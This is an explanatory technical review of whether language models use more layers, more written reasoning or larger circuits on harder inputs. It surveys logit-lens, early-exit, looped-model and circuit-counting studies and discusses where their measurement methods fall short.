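Whether an effect appears can also depend on the measure. Curth and colleagues applied the vector-based measures from the two earlier studies to their own stories. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and varied between model families. Where cosine similarity did differ, it more often suggested the layers were adding new information on the *easier* stories. The logit lens had shown a delay on the harder stories in some of the same models, so the task alone can't explain the conflict.

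Averaging over a whole answer is another likely source, because it can hide extra depth at a few tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to follow answers of several tokens, such as "New York City". The first token needed the most layers, and the second and third appeared at much earlier layers. Once a model has written "New", the rest of the answer is easier to predict. A written solution to a maths problem probably has many such easily predicted tokens, and a harder problem may add more of them.

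But tests with one-token answers don't always show an effect. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, ranging from common sense to graduate-level science. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters of the four options. They found the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improved most. The table shows this layer and the model's final accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark.

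| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | layer 25, 86% correct | layer 18, 80% correct |
| QASC, which requires combining facts | layer 25, 72% correct | layer 18, 74% correct |
| MMLU-Pro, on academic subjects | layer 25, 61% correct | layer 18, 59% correct |
| SuperGPQA, at graduate level | layer 25, 41% correct | layer 23, 32% correct |

Qwen's accuracy fell by more than half, but its layer didn't change. Llama's layer was later on the hardest benchmark, but its accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence of adaptive depth use. For a third model, IBM's Granite, the layer was 32 on three benchmarks and 33 on SuperGPQA.

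This layer may be where the model turns its choice into a letter, rather than where it makes the choice. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layer has a role specific to multiple-choice questions. A patching test in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* is consistent with this. The researchers copied vectors from a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative into a multiple-choice prompt. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The format of the answer therefore seems to become fixed partway through the network. A harder question could use more of the layers before that point without changing when the letter appears. The family stories avoid this problem because the answer is an ordinary word that continues the sentence.

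### Training on the task

Training can also change how a model uses its layers. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models with 20 passes through a set of 1,000 family stories, rewarding only the correct final word. They replaced all names with labels such as "Person3" so that the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom, and tested the models on combinations of relations that weren't in the training stories.

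The study compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them. The study used LoRA only in the attention parts of the model.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2 to 10 relations | High | High |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 relations | Stayed high | Fell |
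| Does the answer emerge later on harder stories? | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers that move information between words | About as many as before training, and more on harder stories | Many more than before training, and more on harder stories |
| General language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

Full fine-tuning drastically reduced GPT-2 XL's language ability, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.2 before training, 14.5 after LoRA and above 1,000 after full fine-tuning. LoRA also did serious damage in the smallest Pythia models, where the researchers had applied it to more of the attention weights.

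Both kinds of fine-tuned model began combining relations at words in the middle of the story, before reaching the question. Doing this would help an ordinary pretrained model little, because it can't predict what question will follow. Full fine-tuning also freed the early layers for the task. In the pretrained and LoRA models, these layers seem to be occupied with assembling tokens into words, which general language use requires. Curth and colleagues think that having to remain a good general language model limits how many layers a model can use for hard reasoning.

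They suggest a related explanation for why full fine-tuning hurt performance on longer stories. A model that already uses all its layers for ten relations would have none to spare for an eleventh. This is plausible but untested, and full fine-tuning changed so much else that the model may have failed for other reasons. The longer stories were also easier in one way, because a higher share of their relations were between siblings, which usually leave the answer unchanged. Fully fine-tuning models of different depths on the same stories could test the explanation. If spare layers matter, the deeper models should do better on longer stories.

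Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, some to predict both questions and answers and others only the answers. Residual erasure showed that in all of them, unlike in the large pretrained models, the numbers used in later steps mattered until later layers. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses its layers. These results fit poorly with a simple trade-off between using depth and handling longer problems.

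Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers, probably because they didn't need any to guess the unpredictable numbers in the questions. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the standard transformer trained this way got 48% right, compared with 41% for the version that also predicted the questions. A model can therefore use more layers without doing worse on longer problems. The evidence is limited, since the researchers judged depth by eye on four examples, one of which no model in the comparison solved. But it shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to do later steps in later layers.

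Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had much less effect. Average results suggested that the model used more depth, but in individual examples the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Csordás and colleagues call this change superficial and conclude that fine-tuning may not be enough to change a pretrained model's basic behaviour. They updated all of the model's weights, as Curth and colleagues did in full fine-tuning, but used a learning rate ten times lower, which could explain why only Curth and colleagues saw a large change. Curth and colleagues also looked for adaptive depth use at the last tokens before the answer, so a change there may be less superficial than it seems.

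### Training for long reasoning

Reasoning models learn to write out long solutions before they answer. Most of the evidence is against using more layers in each forward pass being part of the reason they do better on hard problems. Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in effective depth in distilled models over the models they came from, and they attribute the better reasoning to the longer text.

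The layers that models need most for maths also stay the same after further training. Nepal and colleagues compared the original Qwen and Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions, distilled from a reasoning model, or trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The same layers were critical in all of them. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that, on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was most sensitive to the loss of early and middle layers both before and after distillation.

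*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) reports that predictions stayed uncertain until later layers after reinforcement learning, a difference the other studies didn't find. It used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the prediction at each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats (equivalent to a choice between about 12 equally likely tokens) by layer 10. In a version trained by reinforcement learning, entropy stayed above 5 nats (about 150 tokens) until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

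This result can be consistent with the layer-removal tests, because a model can rely on the same layers and still become confident later. The later confidence also may not reflect more computation, since reinforcement learning may have changed the format in which middle layers store information, making the logit lens less accurate there. Curth and colleagues found that models with similar architectures become readable at very different depths, which suggests that training affects this depth. Training a separate tuned lens for each version of the model would help test this explanation.

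Meng and colleagues also sorted 8,000 answers to maths problems from a single model by how late entropy fell. Accuracy rose from 17% in the earliest group to 41% in the latest. The relationship was weak for individual answers, with a correct answer having a later fall than an incorrect one only about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with the deep-thinking ratio, the share of an answer's tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the network. When they sorted answers into five groups by this ratio, its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But the result depends on how they measured the distance between predictions. On one set of competition problems, replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.87 to −0.70.

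If harder questions used more layers, questions that a model often gets wrong should have more late-settling tokens. These two studies suggest the opposite. Both sorted answers to different questions together, so the pattern may arise partly because easier questions have more late-settling tokens. Comparing only answers to the same question would show how much of the pattern is related to the quality of the reasoning.

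Chen and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, with instructions to use low, medium or high reasoning effort. Higher effort made the model more accurate but lowered its deep-thinking ratio, even though the weights were the same. They suggest that the model shifts computation from depth to length, writing more tokens that each need less revision in the late layers. An answer with a lower ratio can still involve more late-layer work in total if it is longer. In their example of two answers to one competition problem, the wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 late-settling tokens, more than five times as many as the right one.

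## What happens when the amount of computation can vary

A transformer can perform only a limited number of dependent steps in one forward pass, so problems that need a longer chain of steps require more passes. Some models can vary how much computation they do by stopping at an early layer, reusing layers, or writing out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models often write more on problems that take people longer, but the relationship is loose and disappears on some tasks. There is less evidence that models that stop early or reuse layers spend more computation on harder inputs.

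### Why one pass has a ceiling

Suppose a solid object has 60 possible orientations. The input gives a starting orientation and a list of rotations, and the model has to name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so the obvious method is to apply them one at a time. A person can take as many steps as the list requires, but a 32-layer model performs only 32 rounds of computation in one forward pass, however long the list is.

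*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise by proving that a network of logic gates with a fixed number of levels can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate compares the number of its inputs that are "on" with a threshold. Longer inputs may require more gates, but never more levels. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such networks can solve TC⁰. They generally believe that it excludes, for example, determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

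The result applies only to inputs above some unspecified size, so a transformer may still solve short examples of a problem outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved that problems like the logical one lie outside TC⁰. The proof also doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output, such as when they write out their reasoning.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any fixed-depth network can reach. For long lists of rotations, the ceiling is about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. They trained small transformers from scratch to give the current orientation after every rotation in a single pass. Models with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110, close to the maximum list length of 128. Eight layers can't have applied 110 rotations one at a time, so the models must have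 combined several at once, much as a model could combine family relations in pairs.

Four-layer models that wrote down the orientation after each rotation solved lists of every length. Each token a model writes starts another pass through the layers, and that pass takes the earlier result as part of its input. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, roughly chance.

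Larger models also depend on what they write. On two sets of maths problems, erasing the reasoning of open models with up to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the problems are above the ceiling for a single pass, which nobody knows for ordinary maths, partly because erasing the reasoning also erases any answer already written there. When He and colleagues kept the first 75% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on one set of competition problems, the model got 60% right, but that text already contained the answer to 68% of them. A model that has learned to write its reasoning may also fail to do in one pass what another model of the same size could.

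The ceiling limits what a model can do in one pass, but it doesn't determine how many layers the model uses on problems below that limit. On those problems, ordinary transformers mostly use about as many layers for hard ones as for easy ones.

### Stopping at an early layer

Early exit lets a model skip its remaining layers once its prediction looks settled. A readout such as the tuned lens gives probabilities $p_l$ at an intermediate layer, and a rule determines whether to stop there. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng et al., 2024) describes three common rules. The model can stop when the highest probability in $p_l$ exceeds a threshold, when the entropy of $p_l$ falls below a threshold, or when the top token has stayed the same for several layers in a row.

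Shan and colleagues also calculated how early Llama 2 could stop under an ideal rule with access to the full model's final choice. The average was between layers 21 and 23 of 32 in the smaller model, and between layers 23 and 26 of 40 in the larger one, depending on the task. This stopping point can be earlier than the prediction depth, because the ideal rule stops the first time the top token matches the final one, even if the top token would have changed again later. Real rules don't have access to the final choice, and in two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, they stopped far from the ideal layer unless the researchers had also trained the intermediate layers to make predictions.

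Nouns could exit earlier than determiners and punctuation in that study. This fits Riccio and Maturo's finding that late-settling words tend to be short and common, not the ones people find hard. Nouns may exit earlier because they often span several tokens, and the later tokens are easy to predict.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) measured the effect of question type on early exit. In the main experiment, Kaplan attached a readout to layer 14 of a 28-layer Qwen model and used 60 prompts of each of seven types. For each type, Kaplan chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the tokens that exited early were acceptable. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

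Checking for an exit has a cost. Scoring every token in this model's vocabulary takes about as much computation as five layers. A token that exits at layer 14 therefore costs 14 + 5 = 19 layers' worth of computation. One that fails the check costs 28 layers plus two rounds of scoring, or 38. Without early exit, every token costs 33. If a share $r$ of tokens exits early, the average cost is

$$19r + 38(1-r) = 38 - 19r$$

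which is less than 33 only when $r$ is above about 26%. The table applies this formula to Kaplan's exit rates, leaving out smaller costs such as the readout itself.

| Type of prompt | Tokens that exit early | Change in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96% | −40% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 67% | −23% |
| Customer-service replies | 57% | −18% |
| Completing Python functions | 29% | −2% |
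| Explanations in English | 22% | +3% |
| The same, with a fixed format | 19% | +4% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 8% | +11% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing a separate threshold for each type of prompt. With a single threshold that was safe for all seven types, only 50% of the arithmetic tokens exited early. Fitting a separate readout to each type of text made little difference, and no intermediate layer gave an especially good balance between accuracy and computation saved.

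The exit rate is a poor measure of difficulty. The English and Chinese prompts asked about the same 60 topics, so language alone changed the rate from 22% to 8%. Arithmetic word problems are the easiest type by this measure, but three models that had each solved all 60 test problems got only 10 to 28 right with early exit. Most tokens in a worked solution are routine, while a few digits determine whether it is correct. If a solution contained ten such digits and early exit got each right 90% of the time, only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of solutions would be correct.

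Early exit can also damage later predictions. Attention heads at every layer use stored values from earlier tokens, and a token that exits at layer 14 has none for layers 15 to 28. Systems usually replace the missing values with ones calculated from the exit layer. Shan and colleagues found that this worked for short texts, but in longer ones errors built up until the model repeated itself and failed to stop. Layers that a token doesn't need for its own prediction may therefore still help predict later tokens.

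### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, runs the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) describes a design with a few opening layers, a repeated block, and a few closing layers. The largest efficient version has one opening layer, a block of five layers that runs six times, and five closing layers, so it runs 36 layers per pass but stores the weights of only 11.

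After each repetition $r$, a gate mixes the block's output $o^{(r)}$ with the previous state:

$$h^{(r)} = g^{(r)} \odot h^{(r-1)} + (1 - g^{(r)}) \odot o^{(r)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the gate has a separate value for each number in the vector. A value near 1 keeps the old number, and a value near 0 replaces it.

To see whether difficult tokens benefited more from the repetitions, Hegazy and colleagues sorted tokens into tenths by their loss (the surprisal of the correct token, in nats) before the first repetition. Over the six repetitions, the loss fell by 5.02 nats for the hardest tenth and 0.49 nats for the easiest. The researchers describe this as the model implicitly directing computation towards harder inputs.

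But every token went through the same six repetitions. The hard tokens improved more partly because their loss had more room to fall. Loss can't go below zero, so a token that starts at 0.5 nats can improve by at most 0.5, while one that starts at 10 can improve by 5 and still be hard.

Sorting tokens by starting loss also favours finding a large difference in improvement between groups. Suppose the final loss had nothing to do with the starting loss and averaged 2.7 nats in every group. Tokens starting at 10 nats would improve by 7.3, and tokens starting at 1 would get worse by 1.7. The gains would rise linearly with starting loss, even though every token received the same computation. Sorting tokens by an outside measure, such as human reading time or another model's surprisal, would avoid this problem.

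The gate gives little sign of extra work on hard tokens either. It let slightly more of the new output through when the starting loss was higher, but the correlation was only between −0.07 and −0.04, so difficulty accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation. In four example prompts, the kind of word seemed to matter more, and the gate let more new output through for content words than for function words. The gate also doesn't change the amount of computation, since the whole block runs before the gate acts on its output.

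Better evidence would be that predictions for hard tokens need more repetitions to settle. Hegazy and colleagues report that factual answers often stabilised early while reasoning answers improved over more repetitions, but they illustrate this with only four prompts, and in three of them the right token was already dominant after the second repetition. Extra repetitions also did not lower the model's average loss, which was 2.68 after the six repetitions used in training and 2.74 after twelve, although the average could hide a benefit for the hardest tokens.

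Other designs do vary the amount of computation from token to token. Universal Transformers can stop processing some tokens before others, Mixture-of-Depths sends only some tokens through certain layers, and Mixture-of-Recursions assigns different numbers of repetitions. With these models, researchers could count the steps each token receives and compare the count with difficulty. But varying the computation doesn't guarantee better predictions. Hegazy and colleagues trained a Mixture-of-Recursions model with the same computation per pass as their own model, and it had a higher loss than theirs at all three sizes they tried.

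Reusing layers removes the ceiling only if the number of repetitions can grow with the problem. He and colleagues show that repeating layers a fixed number of times has the same kind of limit as a single pass, because it adds only a fixed amount of depth.

### Writing out the reasoning

Each token a reasoning model writes adds a forward pass, so the length of its reasoning is a direct but rough measure of how much computation it used.

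*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people took to solve the same problems. The published study covered seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's main results as two correlations between token counts and solving times: an average of 0.57 across problems of the same kind, and 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. The second figure comes from only seven points, so it mostly shows that the model wrote more tokens on the kinds of task that took people longer.

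Later studies found weaker relationships on individual tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) asked 120 people and seven reasoning models to choose the better explanation for a pair of events. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) examined three of the original seven tasks more closely, including visual puzzles in which people complete a pattern on a grid. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented Italian words. In one experiment, people and models judged whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to *alcolismo* (alcoholism).

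| Study | Task | Correlation between tokens and human time |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Choosing an explanation | 0.23 to 0.55, after allowing for question length |
| Wang | Visual puzzles | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Chen and colleagues | Judging invented words | −0.10 to 0.28 |

Allowing for question length matters because longer questions take people longer to read. In Arthur's data, length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. When Arthur asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, to think step by step, it also wrote more on the items that took people longer. Its correlation was 0.20, not reliably lower than the 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

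The pseudoword study found no general correspondence between reasoning length and human response time. It tested four correlations for each of two models, and only one of the eight was statistically significant. Eight tests of unrelated measures would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. But each correlation used only 50 items, which would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time, so these results don't rule out the weaker relationships in the table. The task was also unusual because it called for intuition about how words sound and look, and models receive invented words as arbitrary fragments. Reasoning length may follow human response time only where the same things make a problem hard for both people and models.

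Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the model needed the extra tokens. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) varied how much gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the original tasks, including one condition with no reasoning at all. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. The researchers suggest that models learn to write more on problems that look hard because their training data pair such problems with longer solutions.

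Hu and Wang disagree with the earlier result on arithmetic. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as with and without carrying, and the harder version produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The two results may still be compatible, since a difference can be in the expected direction but small. The 48 comparisons also overlap heavily, because they repeat the same sums at three effort settings that hardly changed the length of the reasoning. Hu and Wang conclude that training largely determines how a model distributes its tokens. They cite related work in which the correlation with human times averaged 0.34 for models trained to imitate a reasoning model's solutions, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

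Effort settings have a larger effect on some newer models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a specialised processor, cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on competition maths problems. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average answer from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on the same problems, so comparisons of reasoning length have to hold the setting constant.

Failed attempts also inflate token counts. Wang compared attempts at the same visual puzzle, which removes differences in difficulty between puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because people who gave up early made fewer changes to the grid. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this comparison is between different models. The pattern was also less clear on a task about relations between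 objects. Still, long reasoning can mean that a problem required many steps or that the model kept going without making progress.

To measure how much reasoning a problem needs, researchers could cut the model's reasoning off at different lengths and find the shortest one that preserves its accuracy. This resembles finding the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness. He and colleagues tried such cut-offs on Qwen3 models, using the rotation problem written out in words. Reasoning started to help only at about 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of lists of four rotations and 7.5% of lists of twelve. The model also did badly on longer lists with no limit, so the drop doesn't show that they simply needed more tokens. A clearer test would use problems that the model can reliably solve at every difficulty, given enough tokens.

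## Counting the components behind a single prediction

To estimate how many components a prediction depends on, researchers score components by their effect on the prediction, then find how many of the highest-scoring ones are enough to reproduce it. The number of layers a model uses and the number of tokens it writes don't measure this. The count depends heavily on the method, and two reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions about which of two inputs needs more components.

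### From a prompt to a circuit size

The researcher first needs a behaviour that a single number can measure. A common choice is to have the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer should be "Mary", so the score $Y$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The contrast prompt, which reverses the answer, could replace the second "John" with "Mary".

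The next step is to score every component. Activation patching swaps in saved values one component at a time and tests each effect on $Y$ directly, but each test needs a separate forward pass. Even GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLPs and 32,491 connections, so testing everything soon takes too much compute.

Attribution patching estimates all the scores together. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains. The backward pass calculates how quickly $Y$ changes with each internal value $a$, and the estimated effect is this rate times the difference between the two prompts:

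$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{contrast}} - a_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

If the value is 2 higher in the contrast prompt and $Y$ falls by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.6. The estimate can be badly wrong if the rate changes between the two prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens. The head ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

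A common refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the rate over several points between the two prompts. But Li and Subramani found that, on the same inputs, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.36 with those from relevance patching, another fast method. For the same task, only 23% of the components in either method's circuit were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

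Finally, the researcher keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components, gives everything else its value from the contrast prompt, and measures $Y$ again. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains:

$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}(k) - Y_{\text{contrast}}}{Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{contrast}}}$$

Suppose $Y$ is 3 for the original prompt, −3 for the contrast prompt, and 2.1 when the researcher keeps the top $k = 20$ components. Faithfulness is then (2.1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.85. If no smaller number of components reaches 0.85, the circuit size at that target is 20. Repeating the measurement for many values of $k$ gives a faithfulness curve.

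Hard inputs can make this ratio unreliable. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero, and a small change in the circuit's output causes a large change in the faithfulness score. This may be why Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent for a circuit that looked faithful on average. Leaving out such inputs solves the problem but probably removes some of the hardest ones.

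### How the stopping rule can reverse the ranking

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting matters. In it, contributions to $Y$ simply add up, which is often untrue in real models.

| | Easy input | Hard input |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Components needed for 85% faithfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Components that contribute at least 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
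| Effective number of contributors | 3.0 | 5.0 |

For the easy input, 85% of the total is 3.4, and the three largest contributions add up to 3.5. For the hard input, the four largest add up to only 0.8, so the circuit needs a fifth component, which makes it larger than the easy input's circuit at equal faithfulness. With a fixed cutoff of 0.25, the easy input has more components, because the count then mostly reflects how strongly the model prefers its answer. A cutoff of 10% of each input's total would give 3 components for the easy input and 6 for the hard one.

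The effective number of contributors needs no cutoff:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

When $n$ components contribute equally, the effective number of components is $n$. For the easy input it is $4.0^2/5.38 = 3.0$, and for the hard one $1.0^2/0.20 = 5.0$. But it gives little weight to large numbers of small contributions. If one component contributes 1 and a thousand others contribute 0.001 each, the effective number is 4.0, although 85% faithfulness requires 701 components.

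Negative contributions cause a different problem. If three components contribute 3, 2 and −1, the first reaches 75% of the total and the first two reach 125%. A researcher with an 85% target would stop at two and miss the negative component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, accounts for this by measuring the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so scores above 1 count as error too. It also measures the area under the curve. Both measures cover many circuit sizes, so the result doesn't depend on a single target.

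The choice of target can reverse rankings in real models too. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. One had ordinary further training, the other adversarial training to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input vectors. Both got more than 99% of the prompts right. The table shows how many connections each version needed, based on tests at a limited set of circuit sizes.

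| Required faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model needs about half as many connections at 70% but eight times as many at 95%. It has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 to 0.60, but this doesn't settle the comparison because the area includes the low end of the curve, where the ordinary model does better.

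There is no standard target. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, say that studies generally require at least 80%, while *Failure by Interference* (2025) requires 90%. Raising the target from 80% to 90% would quadruple the size of the circuit in Elimadi's ordinary model. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) calls its own threshold arbitrary and warns that other thresholds could give markedly different circuit sizes. A comparison of easy and hard inputs should therefore show the whole curve for each.

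### Counting features instead of heads

A single head or neuron often takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so a list of them may explain little. Researchers therefore train a second network to split the model's internal vectors into more specific features. One such network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), converts a vector $x$ into a longer list of feature values $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

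$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most features at zero. Elimadi's SAEs turned the 768 numbers in GPT-2's residual stream into 12,288 features, of which about 32 were active at each token. In the ordinary model, half of the total attribution for the Mary-and-John task came from 48 features, 80% from 193 and 90% from 343. These are shares of estimated effects, so the 343 features might not reproduce the behaviour on their own.

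An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network, not the computation that produced it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

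$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

They use these features to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with the active features and add error nodes to make up the difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier position. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity times a constant weight. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens.

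Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues rescale the absolute strengths of the connections into each node so that they add up to 1, and store them in a matrix $A$. The total influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If feature X supplies half of the input to feature Y, and Y supplies 40% of the input to the answer, X has an influence of 0.2 on the answer through Y. The researchers keep the most influential nodes until those nodes account for a chosen share of the total influence. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, changing this share changes the node count almost ninefold.

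| Share of influence kept | Nodes in the graph | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar graphs from neurons, keeping only neurons whose estimated contribution exceeds 0.5% of the output score. If all the contributions were positive and added up to that score, fewer than 200 neurons could pass. If an answer depended equally on 1,000 neurons, none would pass. *ADAG* also automatically groups neurons with similar roles, which other researchers do by hand. The researchers choose the number of groups in advance, so it doesn't measure circuit size.

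Attribution graphs can also undercount the components behind a hard prediction. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph leaves out whatever made a head attend to the right word. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues' graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model located that earlier word. On unusual text, such as a request with scrambled spelling, most of the nodes can be error nodes, which nobody can trace back further.

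The count also depends on the type of transcoder. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph omits those steps.

### Other choices that change the count

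Two ways of dividing the same MLP can give circuits of very different sizes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's circuits for matching verbs to subjects were about 100 times smaller when made of neurons than when made of the numbers in the MLP's output vector. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses a weighted count of connections to compare circuits made of different units. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and one of the 768 numbers in its output counts as 1/768 of that.

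A circuit made of connections also needs to be tested by removing individual connections. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, say that most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In their tests on Pythia models, this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the test kept many connections that the researchers hadn't counted as part of the circuit.

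The values used to replace ablated components affect which components a circuit needs. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, so the circuit must include it. But positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's value with one from another text changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. The choice of replacement values can also affect circuit size when comparing easy and hard inputs. If the contrast prompt changes three words in the hard sentence but only one in the easy sentence, more components will differ between the hard sentence and its contrast, and its circuit may be larger for that reason alone.

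Longer prompts also tend to give larger counts. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have roughly a hundred active features per token. A 10-token prompt would therefore start with about 1,000 active features and a 100-token prompt with about 10,000. Pruning removes most of them, but it is still safest to compare inputs of equal length.

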